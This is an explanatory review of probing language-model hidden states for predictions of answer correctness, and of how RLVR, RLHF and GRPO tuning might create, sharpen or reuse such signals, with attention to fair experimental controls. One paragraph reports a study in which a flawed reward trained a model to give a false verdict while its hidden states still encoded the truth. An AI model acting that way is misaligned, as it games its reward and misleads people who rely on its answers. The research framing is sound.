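# How reinforcement fine-tuning changes the success predictions that can be decoded from language models

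## What is a decodable success prediction, and which models are being compared?

A decodable success prediction is an estimate of whether a language model's answer to a question will be, or is, correct. A small separate classifier, called a probe, computes it from the model's internal activations. The probe doesn't change the model or require it to state its confidence. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations present before a model writes the first word of its answer. Given one problem that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, would solve and one that it would fail, the probe scored the first higher about 84% of the time, averaged over three sets of problems.

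After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers usually tune it before release. They often tune it towards human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF) or towards correct answers, as checked by a program (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, RLVR). Tuning changes the weights that produce the model's activations, so it may change what a probe can decode from them. Training with a reward for correct answers might create an internal estimate of success, or it might only use one that formed during pretraining. Few experiments have directly tested which of these happens.

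### Hidden states, layers and positions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token position. OLMo-2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 16 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers each. A 150-token prompt therefore produces 2,400 hidden states, and a probe could read any of them.

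The position of a hidden state limits what information it can contain. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that the state at a position can draw on all earlier positions but no later ones, and that the model generates its answer from the final-layer state at the last position. At the prompt-final position, the last token before the answer starts, a hidden state can reflect the whole question but none of the answer, so a probe there forecasts success. At the trace-final position, the token where the reasoning ends, the state can also reflect everything the model has written so far, so a probe there is closer to grading written work.

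The prompt-final token is usually a piece of formatting, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues tried several tokens at the end of the prompt, at every layer, and kept the combination of token and layer that worked best in cross-validation.

### How to fit and score a probe

Fitting a probe takes a set of questions, the model's answers, and a label for each answer (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). The researcher records the hidden state *h* at one layer and position for every question. A linear probe multiplies each of its numbers by a weight, adds the products up with a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

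p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

An optimiser chooses *w* and *b* to bring *p* close to the labels, with a penalty on large weights to discourage memorising, and leaves the language model unchanged. The probe is then scored on questions outside the fitting set, because a probe that reads a vector of 2,048 numbers can easily fit a few hundred examples by chance. Some teams instead use a small neural network as the probe, which can detect patterns that a weighted sum misses.

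The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve): the chance that the probe ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Counting pairs is enough to compute it. Suppose a probe scores five answers like this:

| Answer | Probe's score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes |
| B | 0.7 | no |
| C | 0.6 | yes |
| D | 0.4 | yes |
| E | 0.2 | no |

Pairing each of the three correct answers (A, C and D) with each of the two wrong ones (B and E) gives six pairs. A scores higher than both B and E, while C and D score higher than E but lower than B. The correct answer scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A tie would count as half a pair. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten leaves it at 0.67, even though the probe then predicts near-certain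 failure for every answer. It doesn't measure calibration, which is whether answers scored 0.7 have a 70% chance of being right.

AUROC needs yes-or-no labels. For labels on a scale, such as a success rate, researchers mostly report Spearman's rank correlation. They rank the questions once by prediction and once by label, then correlate the two sets of ranks. With *n* questions and no ties, the correlation equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a question's two ranks. If a probe orders five questions correctly except for swapping the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth, Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 0.8. Spearman's correlation and AUROC are on different scales, since guessing gives 0 on the first and 0.5 on the second. A Spearman correlation of 0.64 is therefore not a worse result than an AUROC of 0.70.

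Both numbers need a baseline, because long questions and certain topics tend to be hard, and a probe could score well by picking up only those patterns. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Lugoloobi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.61 from question length alone, 0.64 from a model of which words the question contains, and 0.84 from the probe. This suggests that the activations contain information about success beyond what question length or wording provides. A good score shows only that the information is present at that point, not that the model uses it.

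### Four things a probe might predict

Probes in this area are trained on at least four different labels, though papers sometimes discuss difficulty, correctness, confidence and reward as if they were one signal.

The first is how hard people find a problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition problems with difficulty scores estimated from secondary-school students' results. The scores were computed with item response theory, a method from educational testing that places problems on a common scale of difficulty. This label depends only on the problem and the students, so training the model can't change it. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) also used a similar label, derived from the results of many language models on a public leaderboard. That label is fixed too, and it reflects the performance of other models rather than the one being probed.

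A second label is the model's own chance of answering a question correctly, before it answers. When the model samples its answers at random, researchers can estimate this probability by drawing many answers and counting the correct ones. On the same competition problems, linear probes reached Spearman correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. The two labels differ most clearly in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort. From low to high effort, its correlation for human difficulty went from 0.84 to 0.83, while its correlation for success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Noisy labels may explain part of the weak correlation for success rate, because Lugoloobi and colleagues drew only 5 answers per question from GPT-OSS-20B, so its measured success rate can take just six values. They drew 50 per question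 from the Qwen models, which still show a gap. For the smaller Qwen model, the correlations were 0.85 for human difficulty and 0.64 for success rate.

Probes can also predict whether an answer the model has already written is correct. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split long reasoning traces into chunks that each contain an intermediate answer, had another language model judge each answer, and trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each chunk. On held-out problems of the same kind, the AUROC was always above 0.7, and it was above 0.9 for one 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics. Predicting correctness after an answer is a different and easier task than predicting it from the end of the prompt, so AUROCs from the two positions are not directly comparable.

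The last candidate is the score that a reward model would give. RLHF uses a reward model in place of human judgement. It is usually a language model with one extra linear layer, which turns the hidden state at the last token of an answer into a single number, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where people preferred one answer to the other. The loss is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ is the same squeezing function as in the linear probe. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a single score has no fixed meaning. The scores also reflect which answers people prefer, and those may not be the correct ones.

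### Which of these is a value?

In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the expected future reward if the current model continues from that state. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) write it for language models as V(s) = E[r | s], where *s* is the text so far and *r* is 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Because *r* is either 0 or 1, the value is the probability of success.

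The model's own chance of success before it answers fits this definition exactly, because it is the value at the prompt. Difficulty for humans does not fit, because it isn't defined in terms of a model, but it may correlate with value, which is how the two get confused. The chance that a majority vote over several samples is right is a value for the voting procedure rather than for a single run of the model.

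Correctness of a written answer is a borderline case. Once the model has finished, the outcome is fixed, so the value equals the reward, 0 or 1. In the middle of a trace, correctness and value can differ widely. A model that has just written a wrong intermediate answer may go on to check and correct it, so the value may be high even though correctness is 0.

A reward-model score is the reward itself, or a substitute for it, so it is not a value. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026), a standard reward model built on Qwen3 8B picked the better of two complete answers 90.3% of the time, but only 52.0%, close to chance, when given the first half of each. This was because its training had not targeted the scores at intermediate tokens. With extra training terms that pull the intermediate scores towards the final one, the same architecture reached 74.3% on half-answers,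 and the largest model reached 88.9%. The value in RLHF is the expected reward-model score. PPO, the classic RLHF algorithm, trains a separate value model to predict it (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, trains no value model.

Value also depends on which model continues the prompt, so tuning the model changes the value of the same prompt. This is one reason directly comparing probe scores before and after tuning can be misleading.

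### The checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Five kinds matter here.

- A **base model** has had pretraining on text and no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.
- A **supervised fine-tuned (SFT)** checkpoint has learned to imitate example responses.
- A **preference-tuned** checkpoint has learned from comparisons between answers, either through a reward model and reinforcement learning (RLHF) or directly from the pairs, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO).
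- An **RLVR-tuned** checkpoint has earned rewards, usually 1 or 0, from a program that checks final answers.
- A **distilled** checkpoint has learned to imitate the written reasoning of an RLVR-tuned model. It receives no reward itself.

Most released models have passed through several of these stages. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the public checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B in order: base, SFT, DPO, a first RLVR stage, and the final Instruct model. Comparing the base model with the final one mixes the effects of every stage. In every model family the paper lists, the preference stage is DPO, so these open checkpoints provide direct evidence about preference tuning without a reward model, but only indirect evidence about RLHF with a reward model.

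Applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model gives a cleaner comparison. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026), whereas DeepSeek-R1 itself also had supervised training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released one model family that includes both models trained by the staged route and "RL-Zero" models trained with RLVR directly from the base. But even this base model was trained on instruction data and reasoning traces, which its developers deliberately included in the last phases of pretraining.

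Distilled models cause the most confusion because their names include their teacher's name, "R1". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that they were trained for two to three passes over 800,000 examples. It lists Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct among their "base models", but that model is not a base model in the sense used here. R1-Distill-Llama-8B was trained from a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, but Zhang and colleagues compared it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was trained separately from the same base. A difference between the two could therefore come from either one's training.

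A similarity between sibling models is just as hard to interpret as a difference. Xu and colleagues took two models trained from Qwen-2.5-7B in different RLVR runs and located the few neurons in each that best predict value. The locations overlapped more than expected by chance. Both models may have inherited those neurons from the base model, or both may have acquired them during RLVR. Telling these explanations apart requires probing the base model.

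### Create, sharpen or reuse

There are three hypotheses about what tuning does to a success signal. It may *create* a signal that was absent, or *sharpen* an existing one so that a probe reads it more accurately. The model may also *reuse* an existing signal, which stays the same while tuning changes how it affects behaviour. A researcher can tell these hypotheses apart by fitting a new probe on each checkpoint and also applying the probe fitted before tuning to the tuned checkpoint, without refitting it.

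| Hypothesis | New probe before tuning | New probe after tuning | Old probe after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | no better than the baselines | clearly better | fails |
| Sharpen | better than the baselines | better still | could go either way |
| Reuse | better than the baselines | about as good as before | still works |

The table gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for reuse, because a signal that does not change during tuning might be unrelated to the change in behaviour. Stronger evidence comes from interventions, in which a researcher alters or swaps hidden states and checks whether the effect on the answers differs before and after tuning.

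A failed probe on the base model is also limited evidence that fine-tuning created the signal, because the signal may already exist at another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. With GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, Lugoloobi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.64 from a linear probe and 0.76 from a small neural network on the same task.

Some evidence seems to favour each hypothesis, but neither study measures quite the right thing. For creation, Zhang and colleagues found that a probe did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than on the distilled reasoning model, and they suggest that the signal arises in training on long reasoning. But the distilled model never received a reward, so the signal would have been created by imitation. For sharpening, Lugoloobi and Russell followed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through GRPO training and found that probes for human-rated difficulty grew stronger,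 a signal that, in their words, "RL amplifies". These probes, however, predict how hard a problem is for humans, which is different from the model's own chance of success.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) supports the reuse reading. It trained a model on logic puzzles with a reward function that also rewarded one unproved verdict. The model came to give that verdict on puzzles where it was false, but a linear probe fitted before reinforcement learning could still read the true answer from its hidden states. The probe's label is again the truth about the puzzle, not the model's success. Laubrock found a related gap in several base models. Probes could tell true from false statements almost perfectly, including negated ones, but the models' answers did not use this information until after post-training.

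"Sharpening" has a second, conflicting meaning in this literature. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, use it to mean that RLVR changes behaviour by making a model choose good solutions more often on problems it can already solve. They followed OLMo-2-1B over 13 checkpoints of an RLVR run. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, while probes for planted arithmetic mistakes stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 AUROC with no trend. Behaviour became sharper while the representation stayed the same, which points towards reuse by the definitions above. This is only weak evidence about the base model, because the earliest checkpoint had already been through supervised tuning, preference tuning and 200 steps of reinforcement learning.

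Some possible outcomes fit none of the three hypotheses. Tuning could make a signal harder to decode, as Lugoloobi and Russell found in their run with probes for difficulty scores derived from other language models. Or the old probe could fail after tuning while a new one, trained on the tuned model, does as well as the old one did before. That would mean the information is still in the hidden states but lies along a different direction.

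## What makes a before-and-after comparison fair?

Testing whether tuning creates, sharpens or reuses a success signal requires comparing probe scores from checkpoints before and after tuning. These scores can differ for reasons unrelated to the hidden states. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) points out that a probe's score depends on the probe and its data as well as on the model. When the probe's labels are the model's own successes and failures, tuning changes the probe's data as well as the model.

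### How the score can change while the representation stays the same

Suppose the only useful information in a model's hidden states is whether each question is easy or hard. A probe decodes this perfectly, giving every easy question the same high score and every hard question the same low one. The test set has equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Before tuning, the model answers 80% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones correctly.

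To get the AUROC, pick a random correct answer and a random wrong one. Let T be the share of correct answers that belong to easy questions (the true-positive rate) and F the share of wrong answers that do (the false-positive rate). The correct answer scores higher if it belongs to an easy question and the wrong answer to a hard one, which has probability T(1 − F). The two answers tie if both questions are easy or both are hard, and a tie counts as half. So:

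AUROC = T(1 − F) + ½[TF + (1 − T)(1 − F)] = (1 + T − F)/2

With 100 easy and 100 hard questions, the model gets 80 easy and 20 hard ones right, so T = 80/100. It gets 20 easy and 80 hard ones wrong, so F = 20/100. The AUROC is (1 + 0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.80.

Suppose tuning changes how often the model succeeds but does not change the information in its hidden states about whether a problem is easy or hard. The table shows two possible outcomes.

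| | Success on easy | Success on hard | Overall success | T | F | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 80/100 | 20/100 | 0.80 |
| Tuning widens the gap | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 98/108 | 2/92 | 0.94 |
| Tuning narrows the gap | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.775 | 95/155 | 5/45 | 0.75 |

Tuning changed the AUROC in both cases without sharpening or damaging the signal. The AUROC rose when the gap between success rates on easy and hard questions widened, and it fell when the gap narrowed. The tuning that narrowed the gap improved the model far more, but it lowered the AUROC because it moved the success rate on hard questions closer to 50%. A researcher who saw only the AUROCs would wrongly conclude that this tuning had damaged the signal and that the other had sharpened it.

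A probe can estimate each question's chance of success perfectly and still have an AUROC below 1.0. If every easy question has a 95% chance of success and every hard one 60%, a probe that outputs exactly those values gets an AUROC of 0.75. Refitting the probe wouldn't help, because its scores already put the questions in the best possible order. The rest of the variation comes from which answers the model happens to sample.

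### Separating the labels, the text and the activations

Tuning changes three things that affect a probe's score: which answers are correct, what the model writes, and the activations it produces while reading or writing. A crossed design separates their effects. The researcher records activations from the checkpoint before tuning (A) or after tuning (B), on text written by A or B, with correctness labels from A or B, and fits a new probe for each of the eight combinations. An ordinary before-and-after comparison uses only two of these, all A and all B.

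At the prompt-final position neither model has written anything and both read the same question, so only four combinations remain. For the tuning that widens the gap in the example above, they would look like this:

| | Labels from A | Labels from B |
|---|---|---|
| **Activations from A** | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| **Activations from B** | 0.80 | 0.94 |

A's and B's activations give the same AUROC on the same labels, so the difference between columns comes entirely from the labels. If tuning had improved the representation, B's activations would give a higher AUROC than A's on those labels.

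*Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses this kind of swap between models. Its probes take the hidden states of a source model reading a question and predict whether a target model will answer it correctly. This helps separate public information, such as the question's subject, from private information, such as whether the source model has recalled a fact. In a tuning study, if A's activations predicted B's success as well as B's own activations did, there would be little reason to think B had gained private knowledge of its abilities.

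Once the model has started writing, the text it has written also affects the comparison. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) cut reasoning traces at fixed percentages of their length and gave each partial trace either to the model that wrote it or to a different one. It then measured the probability that the receiving model assigned to each answer choice. A researcher could similarly give A and B identical partial traces and record their hidden states.

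The label for a finished answer depends only on the text. But models A and B may complete the same partial trace with different rates of success, so the researcher has to sample continuations from both. The comparison therefore needs all eight combinations only for partial traces.

One weakness of this design is that another model's text may be unfamiliar to the model processing it, which could lower the score even when no information is missing. Another is that the three effects may interact. For example, changing the labels might matter more with B's activations than with A's, so the results of switching one factor at a time can depend on the order. Reporting the results for every combination shows any such interaction.

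### Length, wording and token probability

Even when the activations account for a change, the probe may be detecting something as simple as the question's length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small instruction-tuned model. The model wrote one solution to each of 444 programming tasks, and 40.1% of the solutions passed their unit tests. A linear probe at the last position in the prompt predicted, with an AUROC of 0.881, which solutions would pass.

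Di Cicco then removed the effect of prompt length. For each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, Di Cicco fitted a straight line on the training tasks to predict it from the prompt's token count, then subtracted the prediction. A new probe on the remainder scored 0.842. Length alone gave 0.657, and three nonlinear models that used only length did no better. So length explains a small part of the probe's score.

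An earlier version of Di Cicco's paper, with the same model and also 444 tasks, reported a first-attempt pass rate of 15.8% and an AUROC of 0.754 for prompt length alone. That AUROC differs by about 0.10 from the one in the later version, which had different labels, though other parts of the setup may also have changed. A length baseline from one checkpoint therefore can't be used for the other.

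Length is only one feature of a prompt. Di Cicco's tasks came in easy, medium and hard tiers, and a hidden state could contain something like the tier, as in the worked example. Subtracting the effect of length wouldn't remove that information. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a broader baseline, a logistic regression on features such as a question's year, subject, length and keywords. It counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if the probe beats this baseline by more than the variation between test folds. It notes that probing studies most often leave this control out.

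The same paper describes a test set on which a probe could score well just by detecting that a question mentions 2025. In such a set, the questions about events before the model's training cutoff are easy and the rest concern later events, so "correct" and "before the cutoff" are almost the same label. The paper's own test set therefore includes obscure older facts, which the model probably saw in training but still gets wrong.

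Another baseline is the probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote, which requires no access to hidden states. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reported an AUROC of 0.703 for token probability and 0.677 for a probe on code written by Qwen2.5-Coder. Tuning can change token probabilities directly, so this baseline also needs recomputing for each checkpoint. If the baseline's score rises as much as the probe's, tuning may have changed only what was already visible in the output.

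However, comparing two separate scores can understate what a probe adds. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied school-level mathematics problems with a model that runs the same layers several times. Hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.745, only slightly higher than the 0.731 from six features of length and confidence. Combining them gave 0.797, so the hidden states contained information that the features lacked.

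The gain was less reliable on a set of logic questions. Adding hidden states to a baseline that included proof depth and prompt length improved the AUROC by 0.106 on 680 questions but by only 0.032 on 599 new ones (95% interval from −0.031 to 0.098).

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A probe can also score well because of a mistake in the procedure. To check, researchers shuffle the labels, refit the probe and test it again. The probe now has nothing to learn, so its AUROC should be about 0.5. A higher score suggests a leak, which can happen if the researcher tries every layer and reports the one that does best on the test set. *Refit the Probe* (2026) ran ten shuffles across three model seeds. On a task of telling whether a count is odd or even, probes fitted to shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, while those fitted to the real labels reached at least 99.97%.

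Control tasks test how much a probe can memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced them for probes that predict a word's part of speech. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe had 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network did about as well on the real task, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

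Comparing two sets of hidden states by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were slightly more accurate on one layer of a model than on the next (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the later layer (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that individual words were easier to identify in the earlier layer. Comparing checkpoints by accuracy alone could be misleading in the same way.

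Success labels need a different control task. As Belinkov notes, random labels work well for single words, but it is less clear how to use them for properties of whole sentences. If each question had its own random label, a probe could learn nothing from them that would help it predict the labels of new questions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels to positions instead. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will recover the right answer. Transplanting states from early positions recovers it more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position.

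One control gives every state at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe can do from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

A high score on a control task doesn't always mean that the probe is unselective. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.48% on random word tags, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe explains high scores on random labels, since the representation may also make those labels easier to learn.

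### Same-prompt pairs, splits, class balance and seeds

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same prompt is a stricter test of whether a probe relies only on the question, because features of the question can't help it tell the two answers apart. In the worked example, the probe would give both answers in every such pair the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.50 before and after tuning. *Do LLMs Trust the Code They Write?* (2025) used pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same task to find a representation of correctness in four models.

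This test works only after the model has started to answer. Two answers to the same prompt share the same prompt-final hidden state, so a probe on that state would score 0.50 on these pairs even if it predicted every question's value exactly. The pairs exist only for questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and tuning changes which questions those are. A fair comparison would use questions with mixed results at both checkpoints.

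The point where a researcher cuts the text can also leak the label. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* cut each answer just before its final-answer line, but on the school mathematics problems it cut earlier if the correct number had already appeared. The position of the cut therefore depended on the correct answer, which the paper identifies as a problem.

Splitting the data by problem prevents a different leak. Suppose a model answers each problem ten times, and its answers to the same problem end up in both the fitting and test sets. The probe could then score well by learning which problems the model usually fails. Di Cicco avoided this by taking one answer per task. A tuning study should also keep the problems used for reinforcement learning out of the test set, since success on those may partly reflect memorisation.

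Equal class balance matters most when researchers report accuracy. When tuning narrows the gap in the worked example, predicting success on every question is right 77.5% of the time, compared with 67.5% for predicting success on easy questions and failure on hard ones, even though knowing whether a question is easy is informative. AUROC does not have this problem, because it compares correct answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each. Randomly discarding answers until the classes are equal would therefore leave the AUROCs in the example at 0.94 and 0.75.

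The numbers of right and wrong answers still affect how well a probe can be fitted and how precisely its score can be estimated. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) fitted its probes on 512 passing and 512 failing programs. A tuned model that rarely fails may not produce enough wrong answers for a sample like that. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, one test had only about 19 wrong answers. Hidden states appeared to improve the AUROC by 0.141, but the interval ran from 0.004 to 0.290.

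Repeating the experiment with several random seeds shows how much of a difference could be due to chance. Di Cicco used 50 random splits and chose the best layer separately on each training set. Layer 30 was chosen most often, but only in 16 splits, so a difference in the best layer between two checkpoints could easily be due to chance. Repeating the splits doesn't show how much results vary from one tuning run to another. Measuring that requires several tuning runs.

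### The chat template

A chat template is the formatting that marks where each turn in a conversation begins and ends. Tuned models learn to respond to these markers, but a base model is trained only on ordinary text, which doesn't contain them. If the prompt ends with one of these markers, a probe that reads the base model's hidden state at that token might score low only because the researcher chose the wrong format.

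The same plain prompt can affect two checkpoints differently, so giving it to both doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of small code models, with and without a request to reason step by step. The request improved the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B by 13.4 percentage points and made the instruction-tuned version 15.2 points worse. This reversal disappeared in the 7-billion-parameter model. For the small model, changing the prompt alone would shift the two versions' success labels in opposite directions. Testing both checkpoints with both prompts shows whether a difference in probe scores depends on the prompt.

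### Limits of a correctness probe

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) applied several of these controls to Qwen3 4B and 8B on hard mathematics problems. They split the data by problem and decided in advance that a probe would count as using information in the hidden states only if it beat the best baseline without hidden states by at least 0.05 AUROC.

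Their correctness probe reached 0.81 for both the 4B and 8B models. The best baseline used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, and reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe's lead was statistically clear but too small to meet the threshold. If tuning changes how often a model checks its work, the text baseline will change too, so a fair comparison must measure that baseline both before and after tuning.

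Correctness labels also group different kinds of failure together. Subhnil and colleagues sampled continuations from points along each wrong trace to estimate the chance of still reaching the right answer. Some problems were out of reach from the start. Other traces were recoverable until one fatal step, and some were recoverable throughout but still ended with a wrong answer. At 8B, the correctness probe rated 81% of the traces with a fatal step as at least 50% likely to be correct, compared with 47% of those that stayed recoverable.

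A different probe on the same layers, trained on how often continuations from wrong traces succeeded, reversed this pattern. It scored a fatal-step trace above a recoverable one with probability 0.40, compared with 0.76 for the correctness probe. The two probes also differed in architecture and training schedule, so the difference in labels may not be the only cause. A before-and-after study should therefore use the same probe design and training procedure at both checkpoints.

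Finding the fatal step was harder still. The step usually came late, at a median of 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B, so a simple rule could estimate its location from the length of the trace. No single probe beat that rule at either size. At 4B, a probe trained to find the step did not beat the rule in any of 10 runs, though an average of five such probes beat it under one of two training settings.

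Another probe, trained to estimate value at each step, had a larger average error than always predicting zero would. Even so, its score at the last tested point separated traces with a fatal step from recoverable ones with an AUROC of 0.91.

These negative results apply only to the probes that Subhnil and colleagues tested, and the hidden states may contain more information than those probes found. For about half of the traces, the hidden state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step. The location of each fatal step was also uncertain because it was estimated from only 4 to 16 sampled continuations per point. Subhnil and colleagues think this label noise is the more important limit.

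## Why would rewarding correct answers change an internal success prediction?

A training algorithm could change a success prediction directly if its loss includes a term that trains the network to predict reward. It could also do so indirectly if a better prediction helps the model choose better tokens. GRPO's loss has no reward-prediction term, so any effect it has on a success prediction must be indirect.

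### One GRPO update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO. Each update starts with a group of sampled answers to the same question. Suppose the model writes eight answers and a program finds two of them correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation:

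- correct answer: (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73
- wrong answer: (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether it is part of a crucial step or just a comma. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to increase this quantity, averaged over the tokens:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·KL

Here *A* is the advantage, and ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Clipping removes any benefit from raising ρ above 1 + ε when *A* is positive, or lowering it below 1 − ε when *A* is negative. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. β sets the weight of the KL penalty.

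This formula doesn't compare any prediction by the network with the reward. The group average of 0.25 estimates the value at the prompt, but the training program computes it from the eight rewards and treats it as a constant. Two models with the same token probabilities would have the same loss, even if a probe could decode an accurate forecast from only one of them.

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, write the update in a simpler form, without clipping or the KL penalty. If *p* is the share of correct answers in the group, the update is √(p(1 − p)) times the difference between the direction in weight space that makes the correct answers more likely and the direction that makes the wrong answers more likely. The square root is 0.433 in the example, peaks at 0.5 when half the answers are correct, and is zero when all eight are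 correct or all eight are wrong. GRPO therefore gets no reward signal from questions that the model always solves or always fails, although success is easiest to predict on those questions and a loss for predicting reward would use them.

### Training with a critic

PPO's value model, or critic, learns to predict reward. After each token that the policy (the model being tuned) writes, the critic outputs a reward estimate, V(s). Its loss is the squared difference between V(s) and a target. In *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the target at every token is the reward of the finished answer, and a token's advantage is that reward minus V(s). If the critic estimates a 0.25 chance of success at the prompt and 0.70 halfway through, a correct answer with a reward of 1 has an advantage of 0.75 at the start and 0.30 at the halfway point.

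The critic's effect on the policy's hidden states depends on whether the two networks share layers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF project, used a critic with separate weights, because updates to a critic that shared weights with the policy could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. *T1* (2026) uses the same arrangement for long tasks in a computer terminal, with two networks of 122 billion parameters each. In the critic, a layer that outputs a single number replaces the token-prediction layer.

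When the policy and critic have separate weights, the prediction error changes only the critic. The critic's estimates affect the policy's update only through the advantage, much as the group average does in GRPO. The critic can therefore learn to predict success well without adding a prediction to the policy. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a frozen critic from a PPO run on mathematics as the only source of reward for further training. When the critic's estimates served as a continuous reward, performance rose above that of ordinary PPO, but the gain later disappeared.

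When the policy and critic share weights, the network needs a loss that combines the policy objective with the squared error of the value estimate, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains. *Crystal* (2023) is a language model that shares weights this way, with one output head for tokens and another for value. Reducing the value error changes the shared layers, so training directly improves how well the value head can predict success from their hidden states. If that head is linear, it works like a linear probe, except that fitting it also changes the model. A later probe that finds value in those layers would be finding something the developers trained the network to represent.

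Sharing a network with the value function can also help the policy. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that what the network learns for one objective can benefit the other, although sharing forces both to use the same training settings. Its evidence comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that don't involve language.

Before-and-after studies should therefore report which algorithm produced the tuned checkpoint and whether the critic shared layers with the model. According to *Unlocking the Critic*, the standard recipe for training reasoning models now uses an average over several samples instead of a critic. Exceptions include POISE, a method in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) that estimates value from the policy's internal states, and Q-learning, which trains the model's output scores themselves to approximate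 future reward. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) compares Q-learning with policy-gradient training.

### How a success prediction could help the policy

Even without a critic, a model can earn more reward if it has information about whether its current attempt is going well. Suppose a model writes a draft solution and then either keeps it or starts again. Drafts and second attempts are each correct 60% of the time, so always keeping the draft and always starting again both give 60% success. A model that could distinguish correct drafts from incorrect ones would keep the correct 60% and retry the other 40%, succeeding 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 84% of the time.

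An imperfect signal also helps. If it correctly classifies 80% of right drafts and 80% of wrong drafts, the model keeps a right draft 48% of the time and retries 44% of the time. With 60% of retries succeeding, total accuracy is 0.48 + 0.44 × 0.60 = 74.4%.

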